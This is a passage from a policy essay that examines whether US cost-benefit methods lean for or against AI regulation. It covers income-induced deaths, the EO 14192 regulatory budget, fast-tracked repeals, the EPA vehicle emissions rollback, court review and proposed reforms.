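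In Broughel's worked case, a rule costs $1 billion now and saves 50 lives in five years. Dividing the cost by $75 million, the income loss assumed to cause one death, gives about 13 deaths, so the rule causes a net loss of life at first and a net gain after five years. But Broughel also assumes that $750 million of the cost would otherwise have been invested at a 7 percent annual return. The lost wealth therefore grows faster than the income loss that causes one death, which rises by only 2 percent a year. He concludes that after about ten years the rule has caused more deaths than it prevented.

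The total reaches 50 deaths after about 32 years, not ten. The displaced investment accounts for 10 deaths at the start, and that number grows by about 4.9 percent a year, the gap between the two rates. Lost consumption adds about 3 more. The calculation also assumes growth in the lost money but not in the contribution of the 50 people who survive, though they would go on earning and saving too.

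The $75 million is uncertain because income and health affect each other. Rich people live longer partly because money buys safety, but sick people also earn less, and education improves both income and health. Lotteries isolate the effect of money because chance decides who wins. David Cesarini and colleagues studied Swedish lottery players and found no sign that winning made adults live longer. They could rule out an effect even a sixth as large as the gap between richer and poorer people would suggest. If small gains in wealth barely lengthen life in a rich country, small losses probably have little effect either.

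Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that death rates among experienced male workers in Pennsylvania rose by 50 to 100 percent in the year after they lost their jobs in a mass layoff. A rule that closes a factory may therefore lead to deaths. But the cost of testing frontier models falls mostly on large companies and their investors, who are unlikely to give up medical care because of it.

The figure has also changed a lot over time. In 1992 OMB held up a proposed OSHA rule on workplace air that would cost $163 million a year and save 8 to 13 lives a year. OMB assumed one extra death for every $7.5 million in costs, so it estimated that the rule would cause about 22 deaths a year, more than it would prevent. Prices have a little more than doubled since then, so Broughel's figure is more than four times as high as OMB's after adjusting for inflation. At $75 million per death in today's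 money, the same rule would pass OMB's test because it would cause only about five deaths a year.

Counting these deaths in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis also creates a problem, because the $1 billion already represents everything that people would have bought with the money, including safety. An analyst who subtracts the $1 billion and then subtracts 13 deaths at $13 million each counts part of the same loss twice. Viscusi showed the connection in 1994 by deriving the income loss per death as the VSL divided by the share of each extra dollar that people spend on reducing risk. A VSL of $13 million and a loss of $75 million imply that people spend about 17 cents of each extra dollar this way. An analyst can compare costs and benefits in either dollars or deaths, but shouldn't add these deaths to the dollar cost.

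Comparing the deaths a rule prevents with the deaths its costs induce is useful where a statute stops an agency from weighing costs against lives, as with OSHA's rules on toxic substances. There, the comparison can show that a rule causes more deaths than it prevents. Elsewhere it adds little, because any rule that passes the ordinary test of costing less than $13 million per life saved also costs less than $75 million. Broughel's own example costs $20 million per life, so it fails the ordinary test even without counting induced deaths.

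Many AI rules aim to protect privacy or fair treatment and would save no lives, as CEI points out. If every $75 million in costs did cause one death, these rules would still cause deaths, but so would other spending, such as the cost of a public library. At that rate, the $100 million testing rule would cause about 1.3 deaths a year, but it already needs to save 7.7 lives a year to justify its cost.

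## Do the standard methods lean for or against AI rules?

Both sides in the debate over AI rules complain that cost-benefit analysis favours the other. Supporters of regulation say it leaves out privacy, fairness and rare disasters. Opponents say agencies overstate the benefits of rules and overlook the inventions that rules prevent. Some of these complaints are about the method itself: even an honest analyst with the best evidence would get a biased answer. Others are about its use, such as officials picking convenient inputs or putting one kind of rule through a more demanding process. A new president needs only weeks to change how officials use the method, but a flaw in the method persists across administrations.

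People who have run the system tend to defend the method. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, agree with Revesz that cost-benefit analysis is not inherently for or against regulation. Their agreement crosses party lines, but all three are judging a system they helped run. Graham headed OIRA under George W. Bush, with Noe as an adviser, and Revesz headed it under Joe Biden.

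### Effects without a dollar figure

Only monetised effects enter the net total, and in the AI analyses in Section 4 most of the effects left out were benefits. An agency can also stop monetising a benefit, as happened in January 2026 with the health gains from cutting fine particles.

Defenders of the standard methods reply that Executive Order 12866 does not require a positive dollar total, and that ONC and the British government both preferred AI measures without one. They add that unpriced costs drop out of the analysis as well, as lost free expression did for Britain's Online Safety Act. Both replies are correct, but for AI rules the missing figures have been mainly on the benefit side. It is harder to tell how often these gaps change a decision, since nobody publishes a list of the rules that agencies dropped because the cost-benefit totals looked bad.

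### A budget that counts only costs

Executive Order 14192 added a second test, the regulatory budget. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, gave agencies their instructions. Clark was then OIRA's acting head, and the document is better known as memo M-25-20. It has two main requirements:

- Ten for one. For each significant new rule that imposes costs, an agency must complete ten deregulatory actions, meaning any final actions that lower costs. Withdrawing guidance or simplifying a form can count.
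- The cap. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, each agency's new costs minus its savings had to come out well below zero. From the following year, OMB's director sets each agency an allowance, which can be above or below zero.

Agencies convert all future costs into a single sum at a 7 percent discount rate. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* explains the conversion with a savings account, where $200 million at 7 percent yields $14 million a year forever. The testing rule from Section 8, which costs $100 million a year, would therefore use up about $1.4 billion of an agency's budget, regardless of how many lives it saved.

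If the $354 million yearly cost of NHTSA's automatic braking rule continued indefinitely, the budget would count it as a burden of about $5.1 billion. The budget would not count the 362 deaths the rule was meant to prevent per model year, and repealing the rule would score as a $5.1 billion saving.

Under Clark's memo, newly permitted products get more generous treatment, because agencies count the full gain to buyers and sellers as a cost saving. Suppose HHS let companies sell a medical AI tool that it had previously barred, and buyers and sellers gained $60 million a year. The budget would record a saving of about $860 million. If the tool's mistakes did $80 million of damage to patients' health each year, the decision would be a bad one, but the budget would still record the saving, because agencies traditionally classify health effects as benefits, not costs.

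The order exempts rules that serve national security, but Clark's memo defines them narrowly. The cost-benefit analysis must show that better security is the rule's main direct benefit, which is difficult when nobody can estimate the risk. For a binding rule, OIRA and the agency must also agree that there is "good cause" to skip public comment, a legal exception meant for cases such as emergencies. So a testing rule for frontier models that went through ordinary public comment would not qualify, however much it improved security. Emergency rules and rules that Congress requires can go ahead before agencies find the offsets, but agencies generally still have to find them later.

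In practice the exemption looks wider. *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, counts 93 planned Commerce Department actions that the department labels exempt, some with no clear link to any exemption. It also lists two costly cybersecurity rules that could claim an exemption, a $1.3 billion rule on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure and a $7.2 billion rule for government contractors. Agencies had already proposed both rules, a step they could have skipped with good cause. An AI rule written as a cybersecurity measure might get the same treatment.

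According to OMB's own first-year results, published in OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*, agencies completed 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory ones, or 129 to 1, and claimed savings of $211.8 billion. Only 218 of the 646 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of binding rules. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) points out that the ratio counts every deregulatory action but only the significant new rules, and it questions most of the claimed savings.

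| Department | Claimed savings | The centre's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | $128.6 billion | None of its 118 actions was a rulemaking, and many only declared old tax guidance obsolete |
| Homeland Security | $47.7 billion | Includes ending a chemical security programme whose legal authority had lapsed in July 2023 |
| Health and Human Services | $19.3 billion | Includes a payment update for private Medicare plans that the department issues every year |
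| All others | $16.2 billion | Many actions removed dead text, such as tobacco rules for programmes that Congress ended over 20 years ago |

American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* says it could not find supporting documents for the $25.4 billion credited to letting airline passengers keep their shoes on. The GW centre wants OIRA to publish the worksheet behind each figure.

Inflated savings could make it easier to write an AI rule, because agencies may bank a surplus for later years. HHS completed 40 deregulatory actions and 2 regulatory ones, which leaves it enough spare actions for two more significant rules and far more savings than a testing rule would use. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI standards institute, completed nine deregulatory actions and recorded no savings, so it could not issue even one such rule without more cuts, an exemption, or OMB's permission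 to use another department's credits. The Federal Trade Commission had nothing banked. An agency's room for an AI rule therefore depends on how much unrelated regulation it has cut, regardless of how dangerous the AI is.

OIRA responds to the charge of bias by saying that Executive Order 12866 still applies, so agencies must still weigh benefits. A defender could add that a fixed budget gives an agency a reason to set priorities and choose the rules that do the most good per dollar. But a rule now has to pass both the cost-benefit test and the budget test. The budget can block a rule whose benefits exceed its costs but can never allow one that fails the cost-benefit test, so it makes the system lean against new rules by design.

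The budget's practical effect is harder to isolate, because a president who wants fewer rules will get fewer with or without one. The GW centre counted 43 economically significant final rules in 2025, down from 129 in 2024. But administrations usually hurry rules out in their last year, and the first Trump administration issued only 23 in its first year, before a comparable budget was fully working.

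By early July 2026, American Action Forum put the savings for the new fiscal year at $1.1 trillion, compared with the $1.5 trillion that OIRA's *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) projected. Of that $1.1 trillion, $1.09 trillion came from EPA's repeal of greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Without the repeal, the savings were about $18 billion.

### Faster review for repeals

In a later memo, M-25-36, OIRA cut its usual 90-day review limit to a presumptive 28 days for deregulatory rules that rest on factual evidence, and 14 days for repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face. Agencies may generally presume that a repeal does not trigger the separate orders on consulting states and tribes or on protecting small businesses. They may also repeal a rule without public comment if they conclude the rule is plainly unlawful and their legal position has a reasonably good chance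 of succeeding.

The memo's defence is that decades of added procedure have made rulemaking very slow, and that presidents created many of those steps to restrain new burdens, whereas a repeal removes burdens. This is a good argument for repealing a rule that burdened only the companies it covered, but a weaker one if the rule protected other people, because repealing it puts a burden back on them. If HHS drops the model card for predictive medical software, patients may bear more risk, and that risk is no easier to assess than the cost of the card.

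OIRA tells agencies to quantify the effects of a repeal whenever they can, but it also encourages them to count unpriced "liberty benefits", the value of leaving people and firms freer to do as they choose. There is nothing wrong in principle with counting unpriced benefits, and nuclear staff did so when they cited the value of a second barrier in arguing for reactor filters. The lean against rules comes from encouraging agencies to count the unpriced benefits of repeals while the budget excludes even the priced benefits of rules.

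Some repeal analyses are also much shorter than the analyses behind the original rules. According to E&E News' *Inside EPA's analysis for killing the endangerment finding*, EPA's analysis of its draft repeal of the vehicle standards ran to 63 pages, about 3.5 percent of the length of the two analyses behind the standards. EPA reused the earlier modelling and changed the assumptions. A short analysis isn't necessarily a poor one, and a repeal can reasonably start from existing work, but here the changed assumptions decided the result.

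### The rules that nobody proposes

OIRA reviews what agencies send it, so if no agency proposes a rule, nobody has to compare the cost of acting with the cost of doing nothing. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (Livermore 2022) argues that this hardly matters for car safety or air quality, where established agencies look for problems, but matters a great deal for catastrophes. A pandemic or a dangerous AI system cuts across several agencies' responsibilities, most of the people it could harm do not vote in American elections, and the benefit of preventing it may come long after today's officials have left. Livermore noted that no agency had taken the lead on advanced AI as EPA had on pollution.

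The law reinforces the imbalance. An agency that writes a rule must collect data, explain its reasoning, answer comments and defend the rule in court. Anyone who sues to force an agency to act faces a burden of proof so high that Livermore calls the provision allowing such suits nearly a dead letter.

Livermore disputes the view that agencies are naturally overactive because officials want bigger budgets and believe in their missions. On that view, a system that only restrains agencies will end up about right. Livermore replies that officials' pay does not rise with their agency's budget, that bold rules bring hostile hearings and lawsuits, and that some agency heads have even wanted to shrink their agencies. This is a convincing case against assuming that agencies always do too much, but it doesn't measure how often they do too little. Public attention can also push agencies to do too much,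 because people overestimate vivid dangers, and AI catastrophe has become much more vivid since Livermore wrote.

The best evidence that governments neglect AI risk is indirect. Shulman and Thornley's package in Section 6 passes an ordinary cost-benefit test with cautious inputs, yet governments have not funded it. But its benefit depends on a judgment about how much it would lower the risk, so someone who rejects that judgment won't count this as evidence of neglect.

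### How the methods can favour rules

Agencies want their rules to survive, so they have an incentive to choose generous benefit estimates. The withdrawn guidance that doubled the value of children's lives drew suspicion for this reason. A generous figure may be correct, but it is a reason to check the evidence.

Agencies may also leave out costs. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) cites work by the economist Casey Mulligan, who served in the first Trump White House. Mulligan estimated that four regulators, including HHS, missed $16 in costs for every $1 they reported. If that ratio applied to HTI-1, its true cost would be about $15.5 billion, not $914 million. A rule on health records software seems unlikely to have another $14.6 billion in costs. An average across many rules, some of them very large, is weak evidence about any one rule, so anyone who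 thinks an AI rule has hidden costs should identify them.

The most plausible hidden cost of AI rules is lost innovation. ONC counted the hours of work that model cards would require, but not the predictive tools that small developers might never build. In 2023 the British government counted the profit lost from banned AI systems, but it had no way to count products that nobody had invented yet. In Section 9's example, an analyst who left out the 247 lives lost to a 90-day delay would make the delay look almost harmless. But safety rules also have benefits that are hard to count. Nobody can list the accidents that a testing requirement would teach developers to avoid, and a disaster could set back public acceptance of a whole technology, as the accident in San Francisco did for Cruise.

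A guessed probability can outweigh everything else in the calculation. As Section 8 explained, an official can justify almost any rule by assuming a large enough disaster. An opponent can argue against almost any rule by assuming that AI will bring such enormous benefits that even a short delay would lead to millions of deaths. The method therefore favours whichever side assumes the largest stakes. None of the AI analyses in Section 4 used a probability of catastrophe, so there is no sign yet that this flaw has produced a bad AI rule.

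### Checking the forecasts afterwards

Researchers can test for bias by comparing an agency's forecast with what happened. In the best-known study, published in 2000, Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson of Resources for the Future did this for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

Those errors are weaker evidence of a lean against rules than they seem, because the forecast benefits were probably too high as well. For EPA and OSHA rules, the forecast cost per unit, such as per ton of pollution removed, was often accurate, and when it was wrong it was about as likely to be too low as too high. The agencies mainly misjudged how much the rules would change, because some firms had already made the improvements and others didn't comply. A rule that changes less than expected costs less but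 also does less good.

In 2005 OMB compared forecasts with outcomes for 47 rules and found that agencies overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs more often than they underestimated it. Harrington then extended the comparison to 61 rules and found no clear bias in the ratio. The White House argued in its 2026 estimate that agencies miss huge costs, but it also reduced its total by 13.3 percent because the costs that agencies do report have tended to be lower than forecast.

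These studies are weak evidence about AI rules. Researchers can check only the rules that have enough data, which are not a random sample, and most of them date from decades before AI rules existed. Two findings still seem likely to apply. Where a rule let companies choose how to comply, the forecast cost per unit was consistently too high, partly because companies found cheaper methods that the agency had not foreseen. AI developers will probably do the same if a rule sets a result and leaves the method to them. Agencies will also probably misjudge how much an AI rule would change, because an agency that doesn't know how many developers already test their models can't know how many the rule will affect.

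M-25-36 encourages agencies to check old forecasts, but mainly to find rules whose costs turned out to exceed their benefits. The same check would sometimes show that a rule worked better than expected and should be stricter.

### One repeal with two opposite answers

The vehicle emissions repeal shows how much the inputs can matter. In February 2026 EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks and the endangerment finding, the scientific determination that was their legal basis. It estimated that this would save Americans $600 billion to $790 billion over the coming decades. A dozen economists, from universities including Yale, MIT and Pennsylvania, then reworked the analysis in the journal *Science*. According to AgriNews' *Trump administration relied on flawed logic to justify scrapping vehicle emission rules* (2026), correcting errors about fuel savings, technology prices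 and mileage lowered the result by $1.5 trillion and turned the gain into a loss of $670 billion. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) gives the same figure.

Most people would expect such a dispute to be about climate change, but the economists say the case for repeal fails even without it. The most important input is how much of a driver's fuel savings to count. EPA counted only the first two and a half years. As an illustration, take a car that saves its owner $100 of fuel a year for 16 years:

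value of all 16 years at a 7 percent discount rate = $945

value of the first 2.5 years = $222, or 23 percent

The economists likewise found that EPA had credited buyers with 23 cents of every dollar saved. That choice was enough to turn the repeal's net cost into a net gain. *EPA's Deregulatory Claim Doesn't Survive Its Own Cost-Benefit Analysis*, from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, compares two of EPA's own results. The repeal had a net cost of $180 billion when EPA counted fuel savings over a vehicle's whole life, but a net gain of $790 billion when it counted only two and a half years of savings.

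EPA based its choice on research showing that a typical buyer pays only about 22 cents more for a car for each dollar of fuel it will save. EPA inferred that buyers dislike something about efficient cars, and that this hidden cost cancels most of the savings. The critics answer that buyers may pay little attention to fuel when they choose a car, but still save money every time they fill up. The research measures what people pay at the dealership, so it is consistent with both explanations. Its estimates also vary widely, from 16 to 101 cents per dollar of fuel savings across the six studies EPA cited. Hidden costs may be real, but EPA needed separate evidence of their size.

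Other modelling also counts against the repeal. Resources for the Future estimated that ending the standards for cars alone would cost society at least $700 billion by 2050, including the climate damage that EPA left out. That estimate may be too low because it assumed that carmakers would not make their vehicles less efficient than in 2025. EPA says it stands by its analysis, which it updated for lower demand for electric cars and new fuel price forecasts. The economists also faulted assumptions that EPA had already made under Biden about how quickly fuel savings repay the higher price of a car.

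The budget counts the same repeal as a pure gain. Agencies have long classified fuel savings as benefits by convention, so the extra fuel that drivers will buy does not reduce the $1.09 trillion in claimed savings.

Vehicle standards have swung back and forth since 2000, and each administration has supported its position with a formal cost-benefit analysis. *Correcting the Logic Behind the 2026 US Vehicle Emissions Standard Rollback*, the *Science* paper, attributes the contradictions to selective assumptions, not new evidence. If that is right, the bias comes from how the method is used. But the method allows such bias, because one debatable input can change the result by nearly a trillion dollars.

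AI rules will raise a similar question. Suppose chatbot users won't pay extra for a safer product. An analyst could conclude that they place little value on safety, so a safety rule would have little benefit. But sales would look the same if users couldn't tell which chatbot is safer, and in that case a rule could give them something they want and can't buy.

### What judges do with a weak analysis

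Cost-benefit analysis carries the most legal weight when someone challenges a rule in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important factor. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court found that EPA had acted unreasonably by refusing to consider cost when it decided to regulate power plants' toxic emissions.

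Some courts have gone further, and Graham and Noe list several examples. In 2023 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi struck down a rule that required charter fishing boats to carry tracking devices, because the small benefits did not justify the expense and the loss of privacy. Later that year the same court ruled against a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on disclosing share buybacks, and said agencies must identify benefits that bear a rational relationship to the costs. In 2026 a Texas judge threw out a Federal Trade Commission rule that had tripled the cost of notifying the government about mergers. The judge found that the commission had not shown benefits in reasonable proportion to the cost or considered less burdensome alternatives.

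These rules resemble many proposed AI rules. They made companies disclose or record information at a cost that was easy to add up, and their benefits depended on what other people did with the information. A model card requirement has the same structure. An agency that justified one by writing only "the benefits justify the costs" would be at serious risk of losing in such a court, even if the claim were true.

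Graham and Noe expect the pressure to increase. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, and Graham and Noe argue that words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" should be read as requiring some balance of benefits and costs. An agency that based an AI rule on an old, general statute would then need a good analysis to show both that it has the power to act and that it used that power sensibly.

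Repeals face the same legal standard. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against NHTSA for cancelling a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without properly considering an airbag-only rule. The Regulatory Review's *EPA's Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Will Cost Society* (2026) argues that the emissions repeal also fails this standard because EPA's own numbers do not support its choice. Lawsuits over the repeal are under way. But when an agency repeals a rule because it considers the rule unlawful, the court mainly has to decide a question of law, and a missing cost-benefit analysis may not matter.

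### Proposed reforms and the objections to them

Livermore proposes a Catastrophic Risk Review to address neglected dangers. OIRA would lead agencies in listing catastrophic risks, take public comments, and look for measures whose benefits justify their costs. These measures could include research funding and new legislation as well as rules. That range suits AI because no agency clearly has the power to regulate frontier models.

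OIRA has made similar efforts before. Under George W. Bush, Graham's OIRA sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters" asking them to act, including one that urged the Food and Drug Administration to move ahead with labels for trans fats. Under Barack Obama, OIRA had agencies search their old rules for improvements, and they found several hundred. Livermore concedes that OIRA is already short of staff and that both efforts may have taken people away from better projects. A harder problem is that OIRA works for the president, and a president who is busy cutting rules would be unlikely to run the review seriously. Nor can any review supply the missing probability of an AI disaster.

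Another option is to include benefits in the regulatory budget, so that a rule counts against the budget only if its costs exceed its benefits. Supporters of the budget would object that this gives agencies a reason to inflate benefits, which a cap on costs avoids. Including benefits would also largely repeat the test in Executive Order 12866. A smaller step is to extend the GW centre's proposal for published worksheets, so that each worksheet shows the benefits lost alongside the costs saved. That would not stop a bad repeal, but readers could see that a $1.09 trillion saving came with a larger bill for fuel.

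Officials could also widen the security exemption to cover tests of frontier models, with public comment allowed. The objection is that agencies can claim a link to security for nearly any technology rule, and the Commerce Department's 93 exempt actions suggest that agencies already stretch the term. A narrower version would exempt only tests for specific dangers, such as models helping people build biological weapons or attack power grids.

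An independent body could fix the inputs that swing results, such as how many years of fuel savings to count, or review each analysis before publication. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee reviews analyses, and it found that the Online Safety Act's assessment lacked alternatives. Critics could fairly say that elected governments should be free to revise assumptions, and that fixing an input would lock in mistakes. Experts under two opposing administrations made errors about the payback to car buyers, so an independent body might also get the numbers wrong, but it would make it harder to change them to get a particular result.

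Finally, agencies could plan a follow-up study when they write a rule. For a rule requiring model cards, the agency would record, before the rule takes effect, which tools hospitals buy and how often they switch one off, then check again two years later. The study would take money and staff, and companies might have to hand over data. An agency also has little reason to publish proof that its own rule failed, so an outside researcher would be a better judge. A follow-up also can't show whether a rule has prevented a disaster that was unlikely anyway.

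### The direction of each lean and the strength of the evidence

| Alleged lean | Direction | Method or use | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The net total leaves out effects without a price | Against most AI rules so far | Method, made worse by quoting the total alone | Strong that it happens, weak on how often it changes a decision |
| The regulatory budget counts only costs | Against | Use | Strong on the design, moderate on its effect on the number of rules |
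| Repeals get faster and lighter review | Against | Use | Strong on the procedure, little evidence yet on AI rules |
| OIRA and the courts mostly react to what agencies do | Against rules on neglected catastrophes | Use | Strong on the procedure, moderate that it causes neglect |
| Agencies forecast total costs that are too high | Against | Use | Moderate, from a few dozen older rules, and benefits were often too high as well |
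| Agencies inflate benefits | For | Use | Moderate, since reviews disagree about the ratio of benefits to costs |
| Agencies leave out large costs | For | Use | Weak for any particular AI rule |
| Analysts seldom price lost innovation | For | Both | Strong that it happens, weak on the size of the loss |
| One guessed probability outweighs every cost | For, or against when the guess concerns AI's benefits | Method | Strong as arithmetic, with no example yet in an AI rule |
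| Officials choose the inputs that decide the sign | Whichever way the administration prefers | Use | Strong for vehicle standards, untested for AI |
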